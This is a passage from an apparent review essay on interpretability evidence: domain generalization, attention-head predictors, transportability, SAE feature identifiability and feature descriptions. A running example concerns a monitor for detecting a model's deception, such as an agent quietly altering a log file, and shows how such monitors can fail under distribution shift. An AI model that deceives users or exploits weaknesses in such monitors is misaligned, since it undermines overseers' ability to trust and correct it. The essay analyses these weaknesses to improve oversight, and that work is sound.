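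The shifts may also have been too mild for causal features to show their value. Nastl and Hardt agree that a strong shift is needed. In their simulations, causal features predicted better only after one, and they say their findings cast doubt on how realistic the theory's assumptions are but don't contradict the theory. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a data set can test causal methods only if its misleading correlations reverse or weaken enough in the new domain. That is a fair condition for a benchmark, but it doesn't help a developer predict whether the next shift will meet it.

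Causal modelling would plausibly help in deciding which pneumonia patients need hospital care. In hospital records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records to predict who could safely stay at home would rate asthmatics as low-risk, and following its advice would remove the treatment that had kept them alive. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention this as a task where causal modelling might be worthwhile.

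A developer who can label a few cases from the new setting may not have to guess how strong the shift is. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, analyse a learner that has several candidate linear rules, each using a different set of possibly invariant features, and must choose between them. Given plenty of data from the old setting and a limited change in the features, the number of labelled cases it needs is roughly

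log(number of candidates) / Δ

where Δ is the gap in squared error between the best rule and its rivals. A large shift usually makes Δ large, so a few cases suffice. After someone reversed the gauge, for example, a short run of measurements would expose the rule that relies on it. If Δ is tiny, no method can reliably find the best rule, but the wrong choice then costs little.

### Image benchmarks since 2021

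Research on images had reached a similar result before the study of tabular data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared 14 training algorithms on seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. One of the 14 was ordinary training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). Another was IRM, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on the original IRM paper. They trained 58,000 networks on their test suite, DomainBed, and tuned every algorithm in the same way. No other algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. This is partly because many of the algorithms become ordinary training when one of their settings is zero, so they can match it but have trouble doing better.

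By 2026 some specialised methods slightly outperformed ordinary training, but IRM did not. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies on four DomainBed collections: 59.8% for ordinary training, 52.2% for IRM and 61.9% for one of the stronger specialised methods. Ordinary training also reached 61.9% with a newer network.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a causal method, one that adapts to the causal structure of the data. The method gained two to four points on three image collections when the underlying image network was frozen. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network in one test on photographs, where the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. They note that the pretrained network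 was already close to its ceiling on photographs.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) went beyond still images and trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor data. Overall, the specialised methods did only marginally better than ordinary training. The best one was eight points ahead at diagnosing motor faults and one point ahead at judging sentiment, and the ranking of the methods changed from task to task.

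Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, blame the failure of domain generalization on the small number of training domains. The theory behind most methods assumes that the domains vary enough to separate stable relations from unstable ones, which nobody can check with only three or four. This is a practical limit on finding causes in observational data. Researchers who can edit a network's activations have more options, so it is more surprising that observation did well in an experiment on networks.

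### Predicting a network's rule from its attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a network's internals on familiar data reveal how it will treat unfamiliar data. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules were possible:

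- **Counting:** the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** the counting rule holds and, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

The string `(())` satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and `((()` satisfies neither. Every training string was like one of these two, so a model could classify them all correctly by either rule, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as `())(`, which has as many opening brackets as closing ones but in the wrong order. A model that accepts these strings is counting, and one that rejects them is behaving as if it had learned nesting.

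About a quarter of the 270 models accepted every new string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18, all with a single layer, judged strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on the training strings, because it gets about half of the invalid ones wrong. The answers these models gave on new strings were determined by something in them that had no visible effect on familiar data.

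To predict which rule a model would use, the team looked at its attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. At the end of the string, where the model answers, some heads' weights separated "violations" (positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones) from other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its weights did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

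Most hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends on a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

Hierarchical heads were a good sign of nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the strings had no such head. That 96% figure is less impressive because all 30 models in one group learned to nest. The team also ran a stricter test, in which they fitted predictors on some models and scored them on others by AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

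| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the model's depth, its number of heads per layer and its weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They predicted a model's rule better than its internals did when the settings were familiar, but were almost useless when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. Attention patterns still helped predict the rule in those cases, which is the study's best evidence that looking inside a model is worthwhile. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 may partly reflect the single-layer models, which never learned nesting or had hierarchical heads. These models are easy to classify and count only towards the first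 column.

The team repeated the exercise with 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that correctly moves the main auxiliary verb produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training sentences again fitted both rules. In 59 models, an early head consistently attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76% of those models favoured the correct rule on new ones. The reported figures imply that 53 of all 79 models did so, including 8 of the 20 (40%) without such a head. The head is therefore a useful but imperfect predictor of correct behaviour.

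### Removing the patterns that predict

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make models nest less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which erases any attention pattern but leaves the rest of the model in place. Models with violation-detecting heads then nested less, but models with sign-matching heads nested more. They got the same result when they disabled one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's pattern with its average.

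The presence of a sign-matching head therefore predicts nesting, although the head suppresses it, at least on the new strings. Similarly, someone who has just taken paracetamol is more likely than most people to have a fever, even though the drug lowers it. A researcher who had only the ablation result and described the head as suppressing nesting might well wrongly expect models with that head to nest less than others, whereas someone who had noticed only the correlation would predict correctly.

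The improvement appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the predictions do, disabling attention tends to reduce nesting for both types, as the causal view implies. The two classifications differ because heads can behave differently on new strings. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% consistently favoured violations on new ones. The heads used to predict nesting are therefore not quite the same as those that suppress it.

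In the question-forming models, disabling the predictive heads changed the use of the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads predicted the behaviour but apparently neither helped nor hindered it. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such reversals can happen, and don't claim that they are typical.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the causal view. Across the bracket models, the effect of disabling attention on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effect on new strings (ρ = 0.24). Accuracy on familiar strings fell by just 0.6% on average, so anyone who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. On new strings, the same edit changed many models' answers substantially. Effects as small as 0.6% are hard to measure precisely, which may account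 for some of the weak correlation, but the test on familiar strings would still have been a poor guide to the effect on new ones. The researchers suspect that backup mechanisms compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

Fixed weights did not prevent the failure here, because the two kinds of string produced different activations. Experiments that test circuits found on one set of prompts against another set can show whether the same thing happens to larger circuits in language models.

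### Prediction without a mechanism

Li and colleagues defend their approach with instrumentalism, a position in the philosophy of science they trace to the physicist Pierre Duhem. Instrumentalists hold that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whereas realists hold that the concepts in a good theory, such as quarks or gravity, refer to things that exist. On the instrumentalist view, the statement "this model represents nested structure" is worth keeping if it helps people predict how the model treats new strings, whether or not any particular attention head computes that structure.

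They add that other sciences rely on correlations. Geneticists have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers without editing anyone's genes. Interventions can also mislead, because they may disturb more than the experimenter intended. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive tend to be those with defective p53. A cancer researcher who compared edited cells with unedited ones could mistake that difference for an effect of the edited gene. Ablating part of a network might mislead in a similar way.

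Causal theorists reply that a correlation is not guaranteed to hold outside the conditions in which someone has checked it. Machlanski and colleagues accept that a non-causal relation can hold in every environment a study covers, and that a predictor should then use it, but they see little reason to expect it to hold in all others. In the bracket models, for example, training settings predicted a model's rule almost perfectly, at 0.95, until the settings changed and the figure fell to 0.54. Nothing in the earlier data indicated that this would happen. The attention patterns remained predictive after that change, but the architecture and the task stayed the same throughout. Knowing the mechanism should help in judging which changes will make a correlation fail, but in this experiment ablation on familiar strings gave no indication either.

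The developer of a large language model would also have trouble copying the method. Li and colleagues needed many models to learn how reliably a head predicts nesting, and they needed to know already how each model behaved on the new strings. The developer has one model and perhaps a few predecessors, and wouldn't need the prediction if they already knew how the model behaved on the new data. They could train hundreds of small models as stand-ins, but the researchers caution that individual heads may matter less in larger models, and that such patterns are harder to find when nobody knows in advance which rules a model might have learned.

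The tabular study more closely resembles the case of a deception monitor, which judges many transcripts from a single model. By analogy, a developer should let the probe use any activation that improves its predictions, then test it on kinds of transcript left out of its training data. But Nastl and Hardt had records of who was diagnosed with diabetes and who voted, whereas a developer may have very few confirmed cases of the model deceiving a real user. Without such cases, the developer has little data for fitting the probe and cannot measure how often it is wrong.

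## The case that transfer depends on stated assumptions

A developer cannot test a deception monitor on every kind of transcript it will be used on. Joshi and colleagues hold that an intervention establishes an effect only under the conditions tested, and that extending the result to other kinds of transcript requires assumptions about what the new prompts share with the old ones. Researchers can write those assumptions down and often check them.

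The theory behind this view comes from work on applying the results of experiments, such as clinical trials, to a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that researchers list what might go wrong but seldom say when applying the results would be justified, preferring to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their theory of transportability sets out when an effect measured by experiment in one population can be computed for another that has only observational data.

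### From Los Angeles to New York

In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, and age affects the outcome. The natural way to estimate the effect in New York is to keep the results for each age group and average them using New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_b P(y | do(x), b) · P*(b)

Here

- x is the treatment, and do(x) means that the experimenter assigns it
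- y is the outcome
- b is an age group, and Σ_b adds up the terms for all age groups
- P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York
- P(y | do(x), b) is the probability of the outcome in age group b under treatment x, which the trial measured
- P*(b) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group, which a census can supply.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, derive the formula as follows. The effect in New York is always an average over its own age groups, Σ_b P*(y | do(x), b) · P*(b | do(x)). If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the Los Angeles figure P(y | do(x), b) can replace the first factor. The treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so the second factor is P*(b). Only replacing the first factor requires an assumption about how the two cities compare.

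To show where such assumptions enter, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram. It is an ordinary diagram of causes with an extra symbol, S, for whatever makes the two populations differ:

S → B → Y ← X

An arrow from S to a variable means that the process producing that variable, or an unrecorded factor that affects it, may differ between the populations. Omitting the arrow means assuming that neither differs. In this diagram, the cities differ in their residents' ages (B), but people of the same age respond to the treatment (X) in the same way.

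The formula is valid if, once the experimenter controls X, every path from S to the outcome Y is blocked by X and B. This means the difference between the cities can affect the outcome only through the recorded ages. If New York's hospitals also gave the treatment at a weaker dose, the diagram would need an arrow from S to Y, and reweighting by age would give the wrong answer. The formula remains valid if there is an arrow from S to X. New Yorkers may choose the treatment more often than Angelenos, but the experimenter assigned it in the trial, so people's own choices did not affect the result.

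For more complicated diagrams, *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the general condition that an effect is transportable if the rules of causal algebra can rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without a "do", which can be estimated by observing the new population. Bareinboim and Pearl report a complete procedure for deciding whether such a rewriting exists, and larger samples don't help if it doesn't.

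### A feature that works in one context

The same formula applies to steering. Let X be a feature that a researcher sets to high (1) or zero (0), let Y be whether the model's answer is deceptive, and let B be the context, with B = 1 for requests to write fiction and B = 0 for work as a software agent. Suppose that setting the feature high raises the probability of a deceptive answer from 0.1 to 0.9 in fiction, a shift of 0.8, and leaves it at 0.1 in agent work. If 90% of the fitting prompts ask for fiction, the average effect there is

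0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72

If only 20% of prompts in deployment ask for fiction, the average effect in deployment is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.16

A researcher who reported only the 0.72 would overstate the effect in deployment more than fourfold, even though the experiment had no flaw. If the researcher had also recorded B, they could correct the estimate to 0.16 without further steering, by counting how many deployment prompts ask for fiction. This requires labels for B in both the experiment and deployment. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* states the same requirement for medical studies.

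The causal view relies on the network's weights, which are the same throughout this example. The probability of deception is 0.1 + 0.8xb in both settings, and only the mix of contexts changes. Fixed weights are a good reason to omit the diagram's arrow from S to Y, provided B includes everything else in the activations that alters the feature's effect. A single yes-or-no label will rarely include all that. If an unrecorded part of the activations alters the effect and is distributed differently in deployment, the diagram needs the arrow from S to Y even though the weights are the same.

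Reweighting is unnecessary if a feature has the same effect in every context. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their conditions assume the worst case, in which any variable may alter the effect, and that researchers who assume there are no such interactions can transport more results. A supporter of causal descriptions could assume that a well-isolated feature has no such interactions and check this by steering the feature in several contexts.

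Nobody can check it in a context they never tried. Suppose every fitting prompt had asked for fiction. The experiment would then give an effect of 0.8, and the effect in deployment would be

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (unknown)

A change in probability can be anything from −1 to 1, so the researcher knows only that the deployment effect lies between −0.64 and 0.96. A few dozen agent prompts would narrow that range, but a million more fiction prompts would not. Epidemiologists call the missing condition positivity, which requires every kind of case in the target population to have some chance of appearing in the study. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of medical studies, lists positivity among the assumptions of several transport methods.

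Interpretability researchers are better placed than doctors here, because a developer with a log of deployment prompts can steer the model on them. The theory matters most for prompts the developer doesn't have yet, such as those from a product that hasn't launched.

Recording the context may not be enough if something unrecorded is related to it. Suppose long prompts are more likely to ask for fiction, length also changes the feature's effect, and nobody records length. If a new product brings in thousands of requests for very short stories, the fiction prompts in deployment will be shorter than those in the experiment, and the effect within fiction will no longer be 0.8. Bareinboim and Pearl give a diagram of this form as an example where no number of samples is enough. Recording length would solve the problem here.

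When the researcher labels the context also matters, because steering a model early in a conversation may turn a work request into a story. If the label comes after the edit, the correct weights are the shares of each context that the edit would produce in deployment, P*(b | do(x)). Using the ordinary shares gives a wrong answer. Labelling the prompt before the edit avoids this problem.

All of this assumes that someone has already decided what B is. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that this decision comes before any causal formalism, and that the formalism can't be used to make or check it. For instance, an agent that invents a customer complaint to test some software could be labelled as writing fiction or as doing agent work, and the formula would accept either label. The essay recommends defining each variable in plain language, having a language model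 apply the definition, having people check the labels sample by sample, and publishing the labelling procedure so that others can dispute it. These demands are sensible, and they make reading transcripts a large part of justifying a transfer.

### From the activation back to its cause

A steering experiment sets a feature to see its effects, while a monitor works in the opposite direction, inferring from an activation that the model is deceiving someone. An arrow from S to the feature X means that different things may activate the feature in the new setting. This doesn't undermine a steering result, because the researchers set the feature themselves, but it can invalidate the monitor's inference.

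In Pearl and Bareinboim's variant of the trial, the researchers don't know anyone's age and record language skill instead, which improves with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers acquire these skills younger, their scores still measure skill correctly, but a given score belongs to a younger person in New York than in Los Angeles. The treatment's effect at that score then differs between the cities, even though people of the same age respond identically in both.

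A higher average score in New York could mean that its people are older or that they learn sooner. Without data on age, both explanations can fit the observations, but they call for different corrections. Similarly, if a developer's monitor suddenly raises more alarms, the cause might be more deception or more novelists writing about deception.

Suppose the deception feature is active on every deceptive transcript, on every honest transcript that contains a story about lying, and on nothing else. This example shows how much the meaning of a reading can change while the feature's effect stays the same.

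| | Fitting set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 100 | 10 |
| Honest transcripts with a story about lying | 10 | 190 |
| Other honest transcripts | 890 | 800 |
| Alarms | 110 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 91% | 5% |

Steering the feature could have the same effect on the output in both columns. Correcting for the rarity of deception with Bayes' rule, as Schölkopf and colleagues recommend for inferring causes from effects, would not be enough either. With the old error rates and the new frequency of deception, the rule predicts that about 48% of alarms will be correct. That prediction is wrong because the false-alarm rate on honest transcripts has risen from 1.1% to 19%, now that more of them contain stories.

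A developer who counts the honest stories separately gets the right answer, 5%. As before, the developer records the context and reweights, but this time using the rates at which deceptive and honest transcripts activate the feature in each context. Steering doesn't provide these rates, so they have to come from labelled transcripts, including confirmed cases of deception. If researchers staged those cases, the developer must also assume that real deception activates the feature as often as staged deception does.

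### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often take evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. They sort claims into Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) and illustrate them with a model that refuses some requests.

At the level of association, a researcher finds that some activations h predict whether the model refuses (y), meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal.

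At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the usual refusal rate. A difference shows that editing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that they are the only mechanism for refusal or that the edit will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

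A counterfactual claim is about a single run of a model. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, a researcher might ask whether the model would have refused that prompt if its activations had been h̃. Even a well-supported answer doesn't apply to other inputs.

Evidence at one level of the causal hierarchy does not establish a claim at a higher level, and no level guarantees transfer. Counterfactuals are the most demanding causal claims in the hierarchy, but also the narrowest. Steering a feature therefore answers a different question from observing it, but about the same prompts. Extending the answer to new prompts still requires the assumptions that a selection diagram makes explicit.

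The table, adapted from Joshi and colleagues, matches common methods to the evidence they provide.

| Method | What people often conclude | What the evidence shows | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model uses the concept | A classifier can read the concept from the activations | Association |
| SAE | The features are the model's own concepts | One sparse set of features reconstructs the training activations well | Association |
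| Label written from excerpts | The feature stands for the named concept | The label predicts where the feature is active on held-out text | Association |
| Steering | The model represents the concept along this direction | Adding the direction changes the output | Intervention |
| Circuit discovery (finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour) | This is the mechanism | Removing these parts changes the behaviour on the prompts tested | Intervention |

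*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) illustrates the gap between the first two levels. It studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. A probe identified the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, but patching those activations at one position in the prompt never transferred the task. Patching nearly all the positions together did transfer it, so the model seems to spread the information across the prompt. A researcher who had tried only the single-position edit might have concluded that the model does not use the information the probe reads. Even a claim about an intervention is therefore specific to the edit as well as to the prompts.

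Joshi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that patching alone seldom supports counterfactual claims. A researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same weights with one activation changed and see what the model would have done, whereas a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. Joshi and colleagues do list when patching amounts to a true counterfactual as an open question. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to test, because finding out what a model would have written "if it had not been deceptive" requires first deciding which activations would have been different.

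They also ran a pilot study of how often published claims go beyond their evidence, covering 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Typically, researchers patched part of a model and then wrote that this part "encodes" something. The figure drops to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" aren't counted as overclaims. Language models did the annotation and agreed only moderately about the level of each claim. The result also depends on treating "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, which many authors wouldn't intend. The pilot shows that the field's vocabulary is loose, but it gives no reason to think that half of the field's findings are wrong.

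### Evidence that fits several explanations

Even a question asked at the right level may be impossible to answer from the evidence. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every explanation that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions. If two explanations fit equally well but give it different values, more evidence of the same kind can't show which value is correct.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to learned features such as those of an SAE. Suppose that the activations contain an amount s of speech along direction u and an amount m of music along direction v, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles:

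x = s·u + m·v

An autoencoder could learn u and v as its two features, or it could learn the blends (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, which reconstruct x just as perfectly. Both solutions have the same reconstruction error, so it makes no sense to say, on that evidence alone, that one feature "is" speech.

An SAE's sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature values, sometimes determines whether it learns separate features or blends. On an input with speech alone (s = 1, m = 0), the penalty is 1 for the separate features and 1.41 for the blends, so training favours separate features. If speech and music always occur together in equal amounts (s = m = 1), the penalty is 2 for the separate features and 1.41 for the blends, so training favours a single feature for both. By the same reasoning, if every deception in the training text comes with dramatic narration, training favours one feature for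 the pair. Joshi and colleagues cite research that found that SAEs merge correlated features.

Separating the two concepts requires text in which one varies without the other, so more text of the same kind would not help. In earlier work, Joshi and three other researchers developed a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts. If the pairs vary enough, a theorem guarantees that the autoencoder recovers the concepts, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them. The guarantee covers only what the features represent, so testing whether the model uses them requires an intervention.

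Labels have the same weakness as features. If researchers found an "honesty" feature using honest texts that were also more formal than the dishonest ones, they could just as well call it "formality".

Steering need not settle such cases, as an example from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must choose a gender, and it writes "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine "el". In a toy version of the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might therefore detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is biased, or it might detect men, in which case the neuron's role implies no bias.

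Both readings fit every activation in the training data and the result of the intervention, since the neuron causes "el" either way. Lee and colleagues conclude that only new data on which the readings make different predictions can decide between them. A sentence about a female doctor should activate the neuron only under the first reading, and a sentence about a male nurse only under the second.

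Researchers can get the deciding evidence here by observation alone, running the new sentences and recording the neuron's activation. This supports the view that varied data can provide much of the evidence people expect from interventions. But the data must vary in the right respect, and researchers have to think of the rival explanation to know which respect that is. For the deception monitor, an obvious rival is that it responds to stories about lying. Testing this takes honest transcripts that contain such stories and deceptive transcripts that contain no drama, such as one where an agent quietly changes a log file.

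Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none clearly meets all three. Probing does best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. SAEs get two "maybes" and fail on reproducibility, partly because the features an SAE learns depend on its training data. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a refusal feature found with chat data failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, but they suggest that causal methods have no automatic advantage on new data.

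### Whether a working method needs a guarantee

Many practitioners would reply that they don't need a theory of when a method transfers if they can see that it works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed judging interpretability research by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Concepts extracted from a chess program, for example, have improved grandmasters' play, steering can make a model refuse requests, and probes can predict whether a statement is true. If a deception monitor catches deception in realistic tests, a developer might reasonably care little whether its feature is identifiable.

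Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. In the toy translation data, for example, a bias detector built on the neuron would score perfectly whether the neuron detected doctors or men. They point to methods that worked until conditions changed: edits to a model's knowledge that failed on paraphrased questions, steering that was poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that failed after a distribution shift. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory research. For safety-critical uses, they think developers need to know in advance what would make a method fail, and they can use its stated assumptions to decide what to check.

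This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that formal analysis predicts failures better than broad testing does. Testing had already revealed the failures that Joshi and colleagues list, and the causal account explains them afterwards. A pragmatist can also point out that the assumptions need testing too, often by running the method on the very prompts in question. The two sides disagree more about prompts that a developer can't collect than about those they can. The monitor can't be tested on prompts no one can collect, so any expectation that it will work on them rests on an assumption, stated or not, about what they have in common with the old ones.

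Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. They leave for future research whether transportability criteria can predict which prompts a model edit should work on before anyone makes the edit. A direct test would be to draw the selection diagram for a feature, name the contexts where its effect should shrink or vanish, and only then steer the model in those contexts.

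## Does activation data reveal what a feature does?

Activation-based and intervention-based descriptions can hold up differently on new data only if the descriptions themselves differ. If a label written from excerpts already predicted the effect of steering the feature, a developer could skip the steering. Several teams have compared the two kinds of evidence, and activation data seems to reveal much, but not all, of a feature's effect.

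### Labels that depend on the sample

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that a neuron can seem to have different meanings in different datasets. For instance, someone might label the deception feature "characters hiding something" after seeing where it activates in novels, while someone using company emails might label it "confidential documents". Both labels could be accurate for the text each person had read.

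Labels can also fail within one dataset. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features, using 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones for each feature, with ten active passages from each tenth of its activation range. Labels written from the strongest examples were best at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more active passages as activation weakened. Labels written from examples across the whole range also lost accuracy, but less. If a developer set a monitor's alarm threshold low, many alarms would come from moderate activations, where a label based on the strongest examples is less reliable.

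These results concern what turns a feature on. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues also tested what neurons do, and found that neurons labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4 method had no causal influence on the concepts their labels named. But SAE features are a fairer test, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that may have caused this result rather than the use of activation data.

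### Three descriptions of the same feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of about 12,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some 9,600 were SAE features and the rest were neurons. The team described each feature in three ways:

- from the text that activates it most strongly, as in the usual labelling method
- with TokenChange, which holds the feature at a high value and records which tokens' logits rise and fall
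- with vocabulary projection, which calculates from the model's weights which tokens the feature favours.

Vocabulary projection takes advantage of a language model's last step, which multiplies the final activations by a matrix W_U to get a logit for every token. The method skips all the layers in between and applies this step to the feature's own direction v:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies before the last step. The explainer model then writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. If "pretend" and "disguise" are near the top for the deception feature, the feature makes the model more likely to produce those words, at least when later layers don't interfere. The calculation doesn't require running the model on text or intervening on it.

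Every description then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the judge model chose among three sets of steered text, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Each set contained 12 short texts, generated from three open-ended prompts (one was "I think") at four steering strengths.

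Activation-based descriptions generally did better on the input test, while TokenChange and vocabulary projection generally did better on the output test, with differences of as much as 15 to 30 points. On the input test for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, activation-based descriptions scored 85.6%, TokenChange 74% and vocabulary projection 71.2%. The table gives output scores for Gemma 2's SAE features in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to.

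| Source of the description | Edits the model? | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Text that activates the feature | No | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | No | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | Yes | 54.9% |

On this test, activation-based descriptions beat guessing by 16 points and TokenChange beats it by 22, so activation data provides roughly three-quarters of the improvement over guessing that an intervention does. Each score has a margin of error of 2.2 points.

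Vocabulary projection did at least as well as TokenChange, even though the output test should favour TokenChange, since both hold the feature at a high value. The 1.6-point gap between the two methods is within the margin of error. For these features, then, the advantage over activation-based labels seems to come from looking at the feature's output side, which a developer can do without intervening. Vocabulary projection is less useful for features in a model's early layers, because many later layers can still change their effect. It also can't describe features that don't correspond to words, such as one that tracks a token's position.

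Combining the sources usually worked best. On Gemma 2, descriptions that used all of them scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method on both tests, which suggests that each source contains information the others lack. The researchers also read 100 pairs of activation-based and vocabulary-projection descriptions, all of which had passed both tests. In 41 pairs the descriptions were similar, and in 23 the projection gave a broader version of the same concept. Another 23 pairs covered different but compatible aspects, and the remaining 13 had no clear relation. In one of those 13, one description was about mentions of notable places and organisations, and the other was about self-reflection and purpose.

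Some features have no activation data. In some of Gemma 2's SAEs, up to 29% of features never activated on the text used to label them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these "dead" features, described them by their effects, and built prompts from the descriptions and from the tokens associated with each feature. In the residual stream, 62% of the dead features activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% in the MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately). So for some features, knowing the effect helps to find what activates them. However, most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, and a feature that activates on such a prompt may still not activate on ordinary text.

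### Better labels and better steering

In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight tendency for features with more accurate activation-based labels to have effects that are harder to describe. If activation data revealed a feature's effects, the tendency should run the other way. They scored activation-based labels by showing a model passages with some tokens marked and asking whether the feature was active on those tokens. They scored descriptions of a feature's effects by how much more probable steered text made the description than ordinary text did.

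Across features, the two scores had a slight negative correlation. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that some features with poor activation-based labels are easier to describe by their effects. One example is their "reputation" feature, whose activation-based label scored only 0.6 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. But each score is for a different description of the feature, so the correlation shows only that features that are hard to describe in one way are, on average, slightly easier to describe in the other. It doesn't show whether an activation-based label predicts the effects of steering.

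*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole SAEs. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them twice, by how accurately their labels predicted activations and by how well their features steered the model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. If two of the SAEs were picked at random, the one with better labels would also steer better about 65% of the time. The relation was strongest in SAEs with few active features per token, and it may reverse in those with many.

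The researchers then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This improved steering by about half compared with an earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering scores and label accuracy fell to around zero. But the steering score also depends on whether the text is fluent and follows the user's instructions. A feature whose label describes its effect perfectly could still score badly because it makes the model ramble, so the weak correlation probably understates how much the labels reveal about what features do.

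He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for activation data in *SAEExplainer*. They trained a language model, the explainer, to write feature descriptions, using a reward based only on the feature's activation and not on its effects. For each feature, the explainer proposed several descriptions, another model wrote texts to match each one, and the researchers measured how strongly the texts activated the feature. They then trained the explainer to prefer descriptions whose texts gave high activations.

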